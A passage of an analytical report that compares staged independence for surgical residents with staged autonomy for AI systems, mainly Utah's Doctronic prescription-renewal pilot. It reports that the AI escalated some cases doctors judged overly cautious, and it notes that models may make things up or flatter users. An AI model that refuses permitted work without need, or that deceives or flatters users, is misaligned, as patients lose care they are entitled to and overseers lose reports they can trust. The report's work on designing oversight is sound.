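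The largest apparent benefits of having the attending scrubbed in were in chest, vascular and orthopaedic surgery. In urology, however, the model estimated that the odds of death were about 26% higher with the attending scrubbed in. Attendings are unlikely to make urological surgery more dangerous by helping, so some selection bias probably remains. Kashner and colleagues acknowledge that their checks can detect bias but cannot prove that none is left.

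Kashner and colleagues also report that attendings were in the operating room for 91% of the operations they did not scrub in for, and were nearby and available for the rest. Even the "unsupervised" VA cases therefore had a supervisor who could see trouble or arrive quickly. Residents had considerably more independence in the unsupervised hip-fracture operations in the UK, where no attending was in the room.

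Together, the VA studies suggest that attendings are fairly good at deciding when a resident can operate without them at the table, and that patients would suffer if attendings also stayed away from other operations. The evidence for the first conclusion is stronger. How attendings decide, and how often they get it wrong, are separate questions.

### When the attending has to step in

Another problem with the heart surgery study is that it left out the operations in which working alone went least well. Residents began 917 operations without an attending scrubbed in. In 114 of them (12.4%), an attending joined partway through, either because of complications or to keep the operation moving. Kumar and colleagues excluded all 114 because the resident had not completed them independently.

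Excluding these 114 patients makes sense for describing operations that residents finished alone, but it can make letting residents start alone look safer than it was. Six of the 803 patients in the resident group died in hospital, or 0.7%. If six of the excluded patients had also died, the rate for everyone whose operation a resident began alone would be 1.3%, close to the 1.5% in the matched attending group. The study does not report how many of them died, so the actual rate could be higher or lower. A fairer comparison would keep every operation in the group where it started, as randomised trials normally do.

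The 114 cases are also some of the most direct evidence that supervision is useful. Residents at this hospital usually operate alone only in their final months of training. By then they have typically had at least six years of cardiac surgery training and led more than 150 operations with an attending's direct help. The cases were easier than average, with fewer repeat operations and fewer patients in a critical condition. Even so, an attending joined one operation in eight. Kumar and colleagues see this as a sign that the hospital chose its cases well, since most needed no help. It also means the good results came from a system with help close by.

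Some of those residents might have managed without help, so we can't conclude that 114 patients were rescued. The study did not analyse when attendings took over or exactly why.

### Are supervised residents as safe as attendings?

A larger body of research compares residents with fully trained doctors. It can show whether supervision makes up for inexperience, but not how much supervision to provide. *A systematic review of the effects of residency training on patient outcomes* (van der Leeuw, Lombarts and colleagues, 2012) found 43 such comparisons published between late 2004 and early 2011. In 31 of them, patients did about equally well with either group, though the residents' operations took longer in 12 of those 31. Many of the studies were small. Two of the 43 reported worse outcomes when residents worked unsupervised.

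The review also covered 19 studies of the weeks in July or August when new residents start work. If supervision did little to make up for inexperience, patients should fare worse in those weeks. Fourteen studies found no difference from the rest of the year. The other five found some sign of worse outcomes, including a higher death rate in one and more fatal medication errors in another. Supervisors seem to catch many beginners' mistakes, but not all.

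More recent studies mostly agree. *Association of resident training with complication risk* (Kempen, van der Ende and colleagues, 2025) combined 29 studies of hip and knee replacements. Overall complications were 7% more common when a resident took part, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Deep infections were 55% more common, with an interval of 9% to 120%. These infections are rare, so the increase amounts to one or two extra cases per 1,000 operations, but they are among the most serious complications of joint replacement.

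Kempen and colleagues suspect that teaching is partly responsible for the infections, because it prolongs the operation and longer operations carry a higher risk of infection. In *Elective Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy Performed by Residents*, supervised residents took about 13 minutes longer to remove a gallbladder, with no increase in major complications. Selection may also contribute to the infections, this time making residents look worse, because teaching hospitals often get the most complicated patients.

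Anaesthesia is a clearer example of supervision not closing the gap between trainees and attendings. *Primary anesthesia provider characteristics and risk factors for intraoperative medication errors* found that drug errors during surgery were much more likely when a supervised resident or intern gave the anaesthetic than when an attending did. Errors occurred in about one in 1,000 cases, and none caused permanent harm. Staff reported the errors themselves, so the true number is probably higher. A wrong injection takes only a few seconds, so a supervising attending may notice it too late.

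Surgical fellows, who have finished residency, still show some of the same pattern. In *Comparison of Outcomes of Abdominal Wall Reconstruction Performed by Surgical Fellows*, fellows' patients had rates of infection and hernia recurrence similar to those of more senior surgeons' patients, but were more likely to need an unplanned return to the operating room. The most senior surgeons operated on older patients with more complex hernias.

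### No comparison of staged and unstaged training

None of these studies compares staged training with unstaged training. All the residents had trained in a system that gave them more freedom as they gained experience, and researchers compared more supervision with less, or residents with attendings. The results can help a hospital decide whether an attending should join a round or scrub in for a particular operation, but they don't show how many patients are safer because residents gain independence in steps.

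A real comparison would need a group of doctors who gained independence other than in stages. No hospital could ethically let new residents operate alone from their first day. Keeping residents under close supervision until they qualify is easier to imagine, and some surgeons fear that training is drifting towards it. Kunac, Oliver and colleagues (2021) report in *General surgical resident operative autonomy vs patient outcomes* that residents' autonomy has steadily declined, while senior surgeons say that residents are less prepared for independent practice. In the VA data, attendings became more likely to scrub in with each year, and deaths after surgery fell, but so much else changed over those 15 years that the trend can't show whether one caused the other.

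The studies also end too early to settle that worry. Nearly all count harm to patients during training, when close supervision is most likely to look good, so they would miss any harm that it postpones until those doctors work unsupervised. Of the 97 studies that van der Leeuw and colleagues reviewed, only one followed doctors into independent practice. It covered 4,124 US obstetricians from 107 residency programmes and ranked the programmes by how often their graduates' patients had complications in childbirth. It did not test whether the amount of independence during training explained the differences.

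## How do supervisors decide to trust a trainee, and how good are those decisions?

Supervisors decide mostly by personal judgement, based on what they have seen of a trainee and what colleagues tell them. Entrustable professional activities (EPAs) make those decisions more explicit, but their effect on harm to patients is unknown. The closest evidence is that the ratings US programmes give their residents predict later deaths and complications among the residents' patients weakly or not at all.

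Attendings in US veterans' hospitals seemed fairly good at choosing which operations to leave to residents. But those choices depend on the patient as well as the resident, so we can learn little from them about how well attendings judge residents.

### From written description to expiry

An EPA starts as a written description of a piece of work. In *The recommended description of an entrustable professional activity*, Ten Cate and Taylor recommend eight parts, including the limits of the permission, the risks if the work goes wrong, the evidence a trainee must collect and the date the permission expires. One of their examples is managing patients with cataracts.

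The limits matter because a permission covers future patients whom nobody has yet assessed. A hospital could exclude patients who have had eye surgery, since they face a higher risk. The work must also be something nobody needs to check again. If a supervisor always reviews a student's diagnosis before anyone acts on it, the student gets useful practice, but the supervisor hasn't entrusted them with the diagnosis.

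The risks of cataract surgery include a tear in the capsule around the lens, a detached retina and infection inside the eye, plus anxiety and cost for the patient. Ten Cate and Taylor added the part about risks to earlier versions of the framework because assessors tend to think about what a decision means for the trainee and forget the patients. When a trainee is struggling but there is little evidence, programmes usually promote them by default.

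Supervisors then collect evidence by watching the trainee work, talking through cases and reviewing results such as discharge letters. In one kind of structured conversation, the supervisor checks whether the trainee knows what to do, understands the background and is aware of the risks. The supervisor also asks what the trainee would do if the patient were unusual, which is an easy way to explore situations too rare or too dangerous to wait for.

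No single number of observations suits every activity. Ten Cate and Taylor cite a study by Spier and colleagues of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. The usual rule required 140 supervised procedures before independence, but it took 500 before every trainee in the study reached a 90% success rate. Some trainees presumably reached that rate much sooner, so a fixed count will promote some people too early and hold others back.

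Supervisors on the ward usually make everyday, ad hoc decisions about trusting a trainee without having observed them in a comprehensive, structured way, according to *It does not have to be either or!*, an article on assessing medical competence.

A committee makes the formal decision after reviewing the trainee's whole portfolio. Ten Cate and Taylor have seen several committees reduce the decision to a calculation, so they want the required number of assessments treated as a guideline. They also encourage trainees to ask for promotion when they feel ready.

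Formal permission to work unsupervised may not fully transfer to another hospital. For example, an obstetrics resident who is allowed to handle complicated births unsupervised in a general hospital might need a supervisor nearby again after moving to a referral centre that takes only the hardest cases.

Finally, the permission should lapse if the trainee stops using the skill. Directors of surgical programmes have reported a marked loss of skill in residents returning from one to three years of research. Each EPA needs its own expiry period, because some activities need practice every week or month while others can safely go unused for years. A doctor whose permission has lapsed can give up the activity or work under supervision until others trust them again.

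A training programme can set an expiry date, but it has no power over a doctor who has graduated and decides to take up an old procedure again. The date is only a warning unless a regulator or employer adopts it as a rule.

### What makes a supervisor trust a trainee?

Five groups of factors affect whether a supervisor hands over a new and critical task.

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Trainee | Skill, reliability, honesty, willingness to ask for help |
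| Supervisor | Experience, general readiness to trust people, memories of a trainee's serious error |
| Task | Complexity, urgency, risk to the patient |
| Context | Time of day, staffing, how busy the ward is |
| Relationship | How long the two have worked together, whether they expect the same things |

Everyday decisions about how much freedom to give a trainee should depend on the trainee, the task and the context. The supervisor's temperament is a much worse basis for them. Formal decisions are meant to depend on the trainee alone, which is one reason to have a committee make them.

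Ten Cate and Taylor list five qualities that a trainee should show:

- **Agency:** noticing what needs doing and acting on it, even outside one's strict duties.
- **Reliability:** behaving conscientiously and predictably.
- **Integrity:** telling the truth and putting the patient's interests first.
- **Capability:** being able to do the task in varied settings and in reasonable time.
- **Humility:** knowing one's limits, asking for help and learning from mistakes.

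Only capability is about doing the task. Honesty and humility become more important as supervision loosens, because a supervisor who isn't in the room often learns about a problem only if the trainee reports it. A skilled resident who hides mistakes may be more dangerous than a less skilled one who calls for help early.

These qualities are also hard to assess. A trainee may know that a case is beyond their ability and still not call for help, for fear of looking weak. Supervisors can check a trainee's account of a patient against the records or review a night shift afterwards, but both take time. Supervisors often begin by trusting a diploma or a first impression, and a good first impression can make later work look better than it is.

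### How much do supervisors disagree?

Supervisors can reach very different decisions about similar trainees. Sterkenburg and colleagues asked anaesthetists when residents would be ready to do six critical procedures unsupervised, and the answers varied greatly. *Subjectivity in Entrustment Decision-Making in the Clinical Workplace* (2026) describes supervisors whose gut feelings differ in roughly similar situations. How much a resident is allowed to do unsupervised may therefore depend partly on which supervisor is on duty.

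Pooling several people's observations should reduce this problem, but committees often have few to pool. Montgomery, Mellinger and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Making Confidence of Clinical Competency Committees for Entrustable Professional Activities*, studied 1,765 formal decisions about 565 residents during a pilot at 28 US surgical programmes. Committees had moderate or high confidence in 72.5% of the decisions. They were more confident when they had more observations, but even their high-confidence decisions were based on an average of only 4.1.

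A committee can't learn much from four observations. If residents do an operation well 70% of the time and each observation is scored pass or fail, about 24% of them would pass all four (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). Committee members often know the residents personally, which gives them information beyond the count but also lets their biases affect the decision. The study measured how confident committees were but didn't check how often they were right.

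An overall judgement can be more reliable than a judgement about one activity because it combines evidence from many. In paediatrics, *Use of entrustable professional activities for reliable overall entrustment decisions* found that 9 to 13 EPAs were enough for a highly reliable decision about whether a resident was ready to graduate. Reliability here means that repeated assessments would rank residents similarly, which could happen even if all the assessors shared the same prejudice.

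### Do men get more freedom than women?

Filiberto, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Resident Operative Autonomy and Attending Verbal Feedback*, looked for one such bias in 2,683 operations at 54 US surgical programmes. After each operation, the attending rated the resident's performance and how much autonomy the resident had been given. The researchers put both ratings on five-point scales and subtracted the performance rating from the autonomy rating. Male residents got more autonomy relative to their rated performance than female residents, and the difference was statistically significant.

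The gap was small, however. Calculated from the published counts, autonomy ratings exceeded performance ratings by an average of 0.40 points for men and 0.32 for women. The gap arose because attendings rated men as inexperienced more often, in 17.5% of operations compared with 12.1% for women. Their autonomy ratings were almost identical for both sexes. They reported giving only active help, the lowest level of autonomy they recorded, in 55% of operations for men and for women.

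If those performance ratings are accurate, women had to operate slightly better than men to get the same freedom. But attendings may have trusted women and men equally if they rated women more generously. The men also did more of the hardest operations, although the gap remained when the researchers excluded those. At any single level of performance, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

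The statistical test also treated each operation as independent, although the same residents and attendings could appear several times, so the result is probably less certain than it looks. It still gives reasonable grounds to suspect a bias, but only weak evidence that the bias is large.

Structured ratings may reduce some biases. HealthDay's *Milestone Rating System Improved Residency Knowledge Ratings Bias* (2023) reports that bias against Black, Latino and Asian residents in ratings of medical knowledge shrank after US internal medicine programmes adopted a more detailed rating system in 2014. Other changes in those years may have contributed.

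### Ten years of formal entrustment in the Netherlands

Dutch obstetrics and gynaecology has used formal entrustment for longer than almost any other specialty. Since 2005, its programmes have entrusted each resident with 74 activities, from performing a caesarean section to breaking bad news. For *Formal Versus Informal Judgments* (2018), Van Loon, Teunissen and colleagues surveyed 54 programme directors and interviewed 12 teaching doctors about the results.

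Almost all the directors (98%) liked working with progressive entrustment. The interviewed doctors said it gave them a shared language, so they could name what a resident needed to work on instead of saying the resident was "not performing well." Progressive entrustment also made them reconsider which activities every resident needs to learn.

But formal decisions had not replaced informal ones. The directors had to choose the three factors that mattered most when they let a resident work independently:

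| Factor | Directors who chose it |
|---|---|
| Colleagues' experience with the resident | 81% |
| Number of documented workplace assessments | 59% |
| Own experience with the resident | 56% |
| Earlier entrustment decisions | 26% |
| Non-technical skills, such as communication | 19% |

Only a quarter chose the resident's earlier entrustment decisions, even though those decisions are supposed to determine how much supervision the resident needs. One doctor described residents who had been formally entrusted but whom everyone still hesitated to leave fully responsible for a patient. Supervisors also let residents work alone without looking at the records.

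Some doctors preferred informal trust because they could withdraw it easily, whereas a formal decision felt permanent. This is a serious weakness in a staged system, because supervisors who see promotion as irreversible may delay it for residents who are ready, or quietly ignore it when they have doubts. Making demotion easier might make the formal level more useful, though the study did not test this.

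The low score for non-technical skills is just as worrying, given how much weight ten Cate and Taylor place on honesty and humility. Most of the directors (59%) disagreed that a resident entrusted with every activity in the curriculum was a competent gynaecologist, and they pointed to gaps such as communication and collaboration. The study covers one specialty and reports only supervisors' opinions, so it can't show whether patients fared better or worse.

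### Surgery in the United States and training in Canada

The United States has since introduced EPAs on a much larger scale. General surgery programmes began using them in July 2023, and residents applying for the 2028 qualifying exam will have to submit a record of their EPA assessments. The American Board of Surgery's *SAGES 2025 ABS Update* (2025) reports more than 525,000 assessments by October 2025. Two US specialty boards expect to use EPAs in certification decisions by 2028, according to the American Board of Medical Specialties' *ABMS Member Boards Prepare for CBME Implementation* (2026).

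Use of EPAs was very uneven in the first year. *Experience With EPAs During the Year of Progressive Engagement* (2025) found that individual institutions submitted between 1 and 1,525 assessments. There were 10,770 assessments for gallbladder disease but only 131 for severe pancreatitis, so committees will know far more about how residents handle common problems than rare and dangerous ones. Residents filled in just over half the assessments themselves.

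Diaconescu, Kasmirski and colleagues (2026), in *The Path to Independence*, used two years of national data on nearly 10,000 residents to see when most reach indirect supervision. For soft tissue infections, more than half had an average rating at that level or higher in their second year. Most reached it for appendix and gallbladder operations in the third year, and for colon and groin hernia operations in the fourth. The researchers hope programmes can use these milestones to spot residents who are falling behind.

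A rise in ratings with experience is weak evidence that the ratings are accurate, because attendings generally know which year a resident is in and may expect more of a fourth-year resident before the operation starts. A benchmark built from such ratings shows what attendings usually think of residents at each stage, but it does not measure patient outcomes.

The assessments don't always help trainees improve either. *Doing well* (Brian, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) found that written comments on surgical fellows' EPA assessments contained limited technical feedback. *Exploring the Failed Implementation of an Entrustable Professional Activities-Based Curriculum* (Moschinski-van Treel, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) investigated why doctors at a German children's hospital did not use an EPA-based curriculum after long asking for one.

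Canada has built EPA assessments into specialist training nationwide under a reform called Competence by Design. *Design and Implementation of a National Program of Assessment Model* (Cheung, Bhanji and colleagues, 2024) describes the reform's assessment model. A 2026 review, *Approaches to the Evaluation of Competency-Based Health Professions Education Implementation*, lists surveys, interviews and focus groups with Canadian residents among the evaluations of educational outcomes. Such studies can show whether residents find the system useful or burdensome, but not whether it protects patients.

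### Do ratings predict what happens to patients?

A good entrustment decision should predict how safely a doctor works afterwards. Researchers have tested this mainly with milestones, a related US system that ACGME introduced in 2013. Programmes use milestones to rate every resident twice a year on skills such as patient care, medical knowledge and professionalism. On the usual five-point scale, level 4 means ready for unsupervised practice. Milestones rate the person, so these studies are only indirect evidence about EPAs, which concern a piece of work.

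The largest study found no link between residents' milestone ratings and their later patients' outcomes. In *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024) followed 6,898 newly trained hospital doctors through 455,120 hospital stays by older Americans. Patients of doctors with high ratings were 2.7% more likely to die within seven days than patients of doctors with low ratings, but the confidence interval ranged from 5.2% less likely to 10.6% more likely. Ratings did not predict readmissions or length of stay either.

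Scores on the certification exam did predict deaths. Patients whose doctors scored in the top quarter were 8.0% less likely to die within seven days than those whose doctors scored in the bottom quarter. Since 3.5% of all patients died in that time, the difference is roughly three deaths per 1,000 hospital stays. The analysis compared doctors within the same hospital, so differences between hospitals don't explain the gap in deaths.

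Surprisingly, an exam predicted patient deaths better than years of observation by supervisors. One likely reason is that every doctor takes the same exam, while each programme applies the rating scale in its own way. The exam can't show whether a doctor admits mistakes or calls for help, so it could complement supervisors' judgement but not replace it.

A study of general surgery also found no clear link between residents' ratings and their patients' outcomes. The study, by Kendrick and colleagues and cited in *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice* (Chen, Mylod and colleagues, 2025), compared the final-year ratings of 701 residents with the results of 12,400 operations they did early in independent practice. Complications followed 23% of operations by surgeons whose programmes had rated them proficient and 22% of operations by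 those rated not yet proficient. About 5% of patients in each group died.

Smith, Yamazaki and colleagues (2024), in *Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education Milestone Training Ratings*, found a link in vascular surgery. They matched the ratings that 327 new surgeons had received six months before graduation to the surgeons' 4,213 repairs of a bulging aorta, the body's main artery. They used only the 15 ratings that experts considered relevant to the operation, and they compared surgeons with others from the same programme.

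The link depended heavily on how generously the programme rated its trainees. In the table, an odds ratio below 1 means surgeons rated one point higher had fewer major complications.

| Programme's average rating | Odds ratio for each extra point (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| 3.50 | 0.50 (0.26 to 0.95) |
| 3.75 | 0.68 (0.44 to 1.03) |
| 4.00 | 0.92 (0.65 to 1.29) |
| 4.25 | 1.24 (0.77 to 2.00) |

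The link between ratings and complications is clear only at a programme average of 3.50, and three quarters of programmes averaged at least 3.77. In a typical programme, with an average close to 4, the link was not reliable. Smith and colleagues suggest that programmes with low averages may use the whole scale and resist grade inflation. That would make their ratings more informative, but the pattern needs confirming in other data, especially since half the surgeons had done no more than eight of these operations.

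Wirtalla, Finn and colleagues (2024), in *The Predictive Performance of General Surgery Milestones on Post-Graduation Outcomes*, also found that ratings had some predictive value. They used machine learning to search 120 features of 278 surgeons' ratings for links with patient deaths or serious complications. Surgeons with worse results had averaged 2.86 on one patient-care rating, compared with 3.04 for the others. With so many features and so few surgeons, some of the links could be due to chance.

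The most informative ratings in that study came 12 to 18 months before graduation. By the final assessment, most residents' scores were too similar to tell them apart. Chen and colleagues note that programme directors may mistake level 4 for a graduation requirement, which would give them a reason to award it to nearly everyone. The final assessment may therefore be the least useful for deciding who is ready to practise independently, even though it comes closest to that point.

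Ratings are somewhat better at predicting how patients feel about a doctor. Chen and colleagues linked the ratings of 1,349 new doctors to 87,885 patient surveys. Doctors with higher communication ratings received the top overall score from 83.2% of patients, compared with 79.7% for those with lower ratings. *Trainee Physician Milestone Ratings and Patient Complaints in Early Posttraining Practice* (2023) covered 9,340 doctors. Those with the lowest ratings for professionalism and communication were 1.2 times as likely to be in the group with the most complaints. Both links are modest, but they involve skills the Dutch supervisors admitted to neglecting.

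Ratings may still be useful despite these null results. The studies include only residents who were allowed to graduate, so they can't show how the patients of those held back would have fared. A low rating may also lead a programme to give a resident extra help. If the help works, the rating has protected patients, but it will no longer predict bad outcomes. Even so, a hospital choosing between two graduates would learn little from these ratings about their patients' chances of survival.

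### Have EPAs made patients safer?

No study has yet linked EPA ratings to what later happens to a doctor's patients. *Research Agenda for Entrustable Professional Activities Among US Surgical Specialties* (2025) lists patient outcomes and bias as areas that need research.

The wider literature has a similar gap. Shorey, Lau and colleagues (2019), in *Entrustable professional activities in health care education*, reviewed 80 articles published up to May 2018 and concluded that high-level evidence on the efficacy of EPAs "is still lacking", particularly for undergraduates, teaching staff, and regions such as Asia and Africa. Only half the articles were research reports. More than a third focused on choosing which activities should count as EPAs, which is a necessary first step but can't show whether EPAs work.

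Advocates reply that a formal process is valuable even without such proof. Jonker, Klasen and colleagues (2024), in *Entrustment with health care tasks*, argue that the process makes changes in a trainee's responsibility defensible and helps supervisors choose the right level of supervision. They say only that giving trainees tasks after establishing their readiness "could have a positive impact on patient safety". Another argument, from ten Cate and colleagues, is that doctors who never take responsibility during training may be less safe later.

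These arguments are reasonable, since hospitals have to trust trainees somehow and a written permission is easier to question than a gut feeling. But they support EPAs only as a way to make decisions clearer. Clearer decisions can prevent harm only if supervisors follow them, and many of the Dutch doctors relied on their own judgement instead.

US surgery may eventually provide a better test, because programmes have adopted EPAs at such different rates. Researchers could compare patient complication rates between graduates of programmes that use EPAs heavily and graduates of programmes that barely use them. They would have to account for a selection effect, since a programme that assesses its residents diligently probably teaches them well in other ways.

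## How is AI autonomy being expanded in stages today?

Utah is giving an AI system more autonomy in stages for prescription renewals, and California does the same for driverless cars. Staged schemes for software agents exist mostly as published designs. Waymo's driverless cars have the best safety results of these systems, but those results can't show whether staging made the cars safer.

### Proposals to license clinical AI

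Eric Bressman and colleagues argued in JAMA Internal Medicine in 2025 that regulators should treat generative AI in health care like a human clinician, who needs a licence and a supervisor. Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel endorsed this in JAMA in April 2026. They think the approach matters most for systems that set their own goals, plan the steps and carry them out without supervision.

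Bergman described the plan in an interview with Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. An AI system offering primary care in a rural clinic would go through four steps:

1. It passes all three parts of the US medical licensing exam, plus any relevant specialty exams, with scores at or above the median of recent human candidates.
2. It works in the clinic under supervision, as a resident does, while clinicians review its cases. It must perform adequately on a set number of patients.
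3. It gets a licence for a defined scope in that setting. For example, it might take histories and recommend next steps but not prescribe without a clinician.
4. It renews the licence every year or two, with monitoring in between.

The exam is probably the weakest of these triggers. Another article from Penn LDI argues that passing a board-style exam is no longer a meaningful benchmark, because a model can excel at test questions and still make things up, flatter the user or behave unpredictably in a real clinic. Certification exam scores predicted deaths among the patients of newly trained hospital doctors, but all those doctors had spent years treating patients under supervision, so we can't infer from this what a high score means for an AI system.

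The supervised period tests the system on real patients in the place where it will work. Bergman thinks each hospital should also measure results on its own patients, because good reports from a vendor do not guarantee that the system will perform well there. This lesson comes from the Epic Sepsis Model, a tool for predicting dangerous infections.

Under the plan, Congress would create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developer fees, to certify these systems. Bergman argues for giving AI this much freedom because a system that handles some care alone adds to the supply of care, while tools that help doctors work faster are still limited by the number of doctors a country has.

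*From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) proposes a more cautious set of stages. At first the system only flags possible problems. Once there is evidence that it is reliable, it may recommend actions, and a human reviews everything it produces. At the highest stage it may act directly in a few defined situations, still under supervision. Like the licensing plan, this proposal is not supported by data on patient outcomes.

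### Utah's prescription pilot

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs through Doctronic, an AI service that charges $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). State and federal laws don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah waived its own requirements, and the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

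In October 2025, Utah and Doctronic signed terms for an AI system that renews prescriptions, set out in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The system checks a prescription database for a more recent prescription, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in health. It can approve a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days, or pass the case to a doctor. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

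The agreement set out three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a Utah-licensed doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, the system sends renewals itself and doctors review all of them afterwards.
3. After that, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

In phase two the patient may already have taken the drug by the time a doctor sees a mistake.

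The state has since tightened the first trigger. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now needs its own 250 prescriptions before it can advance, and the office must approve the move. This is an improvement because 250 successful renewals of blood pressure pills are little evidence of how well an AI will handle antidepressants. Medical educators entrust residents with one activity at a time for the same reason.

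The original drug list has at least nine classes, including heart drugs, mental health drugs and blood thinners. If the new groups follow those classes, doctors will have to check at least 2,250 renewals before the system can send renewals in every class itself.

A count of 250 shows only how much the system has been used. The agreement also lists quality measures for phase one, such as how often doctors agree with the system, but sets no pass mark for any of them. Another measure is the share of eligible requests the system approves, which could rise if the system became less careful. Phase three adds patient satisfaction and speed, which matter to patients but don't measure safety.

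The agreement also sets no criteria for moving the system back to an earlier phase, though the state can change or end the pilot at any time, for any reason.

### What have Utah's results shown?

In its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit about three months into the pilot. In cases where its system and the doctors disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at most. An outside team that tried to make the system misbehave found possible vulnerabilities, but the office judged that the pilot's safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

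In May, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases over the first five months. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, they asked for more information, and a second doctor reviewed the case. In total, at least one doctor found the renewal appropriate for 97% of the recommendations.

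The 97% figure is biased upward because a second doctor looked only at cases where the first had not approved the renewal. This review could raise the rate but not lower it. A fairer test would also send a sample of the approved renewals to a second doctor, who might object to some of them.

The system declined to renew in the other 28% of cases. Doctors thought 31% of the clinical escalations were overly cautious. An unnecessary escalation is safer than a wrong renewal, but it takes up a doctor's time and delays the patient. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. Tuning may well improve the system, but its existing record would not fully apply to a more permissive version. Regular updates are expected under the agreement, but it has no rule for restarting the count after one.

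The reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information the system had gathered. If the system failed to ask about a symptom, the doctor reading the case might not notice the gap and would then agree with the system. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other and that an independent evaluation had begun.

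Agreement with doctors is also only an indirect measure of patient outcomes. Doctronic must report any harm it learns of, but its figures may miss a patient who has a bad reaction and goes to another clinic.

Progress has been slow. Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one after seven months. Nonalgorithmic, citing the Utah public radio station KUER, reports that the service received 2,317 requests from January to September and that the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. If only those completed requests count towards the targets, at most two groups of medicines could have reached 250 by the end of September.

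Fierce Healthcare writes that the company will check 10% of cases in phase two, but the agreement requires doctors to review all of the next 1,000. A 10% sample would leave about 900 of those patients without review by a doctor.

### Objections to the pilot

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the state to suspend the pilot immediately. In its letter of 20 April, the board said it learned of the agreement only after the service was live. It also argued that refills are not routine, because a doctor renewing a drug should check the dose, side effects, new interactions and whether the drug still works. Without these checks, a patient may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

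The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argues that the pilot already met the standard of care because a doctor reviewed every refill. It adds that medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch and that the system asks about the issues the board listed.

This is a good defence of phase one but a weaker answer to the board, which worries mainly about what happens once doctors no longer check first. The state relies on the staging to address that worry, so its answer depends on whether the triggers can detect a system that isn't ready.

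The American College of Physicians objects to any plan that lets an AI system approve renewals without a doctor's review at the time, because a doctor may spot a worsening condition when handling a refill request. On this view, no agreement rate would justify phase two, so the dispute with Utah is partly about whether a good record can ever replace a doctor's review.

Other critics focus on how little evidence existed at the start. Doctronic's application cited a study, co-written by its founders, in which its treatment plans matched those of clinicians in 99.2% of 500 online urgent-care visits. Urgent care is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug for years.

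*Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, calls the pilot's safeguards meaningful. According to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*, it also criticises the thin evidence before launch and unresolved questions about accountability, and recommends independent evaluation and public reporting.

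The state says that every prescription carries a licensed doctor's name and that patients can still sue. But the agreement shields that doctor from state discipline for acting as the named prescriber, provided the doctor has no direct contact with the patient. The doctor therefore has much less reason to watch closely than an attending who answers for a resident's work.

The state has responded to some of the criticism. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to require access to the patient's existing health records. The slides for the medical board list better use of those records and outside checks of the company's data among the planned improvements. The board now has a working group that discusses new proposals with the office.

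### Newer Utah pilots have clearer triggers

Utah has since approved several more medical pilots, including three in October 2026 that could eventually let AI provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). The newer agreements set numerical criteria for advancement.

The table compares Doctronic with Legion Health, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, and with the "care pathway" pilots. In those pilots, an AI system may also diagnose and treat a few conditions, such as mild acne. A hard stop is a circumstance in which the system must hand the case to a person.

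| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Care pathway pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors review before issue | 250 prescriptions per medicine group | First 250 requests | Every prescription at first, by two doctors |
| Agreement needed to advance | No figure in the agreement | Over 98% | At least 95%, with no missed hard stops |
| Next phase | Doctors review 1,000 afterwards | Doctors review 1,000 afterwards; over 99% agreement needed | Doctors review cases weekly afterwards |
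| Long-term checks | 5% to 10% each month | Random sample each month | At least 10% each month |

Doctronic's early results would not have met Legion's standard, whether we use the 91% or the 97% figure. The comparison is rough because Legion handles a narrower set of drugs and may count agreement differently, but it shows how much the outcome depends on where a regulator sets the pass mark.

The care pathway pilots have a lower required rate even though starting a treatment is riskier than continuing one. The ban on missed hard stops partly makes up for this. Disagreeing with doctors about which acne cream to use carries little danger, but prescribing to a pregnant patient who should have been referred is a serious mistake that would not show up in an average.

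These pilots also have a demotion rule. After a critical system failure, data breach or severe adverse event, doctors must immediately go back to reviewing every decision, and the incident must be reported to regulators within 24 hours. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has not yet published results showing whether Legion's numbers work as intended, and the care pathway pilots are even newer.

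Utah is considering a more permanent version. One long-term model in its slides for the medical board, called "physician licensure", would combine federal evaluation of a system's training with a "digital residency" that the state monitors.

### Driverless cars in California

Of the three settings, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has the longest-running staged scheme. It began issuing permits to test autonomous vehicles with a safety driver in 2014 and began accepting applications to test without one in 2018.

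| DMV permit | What it allows |
|---|---|
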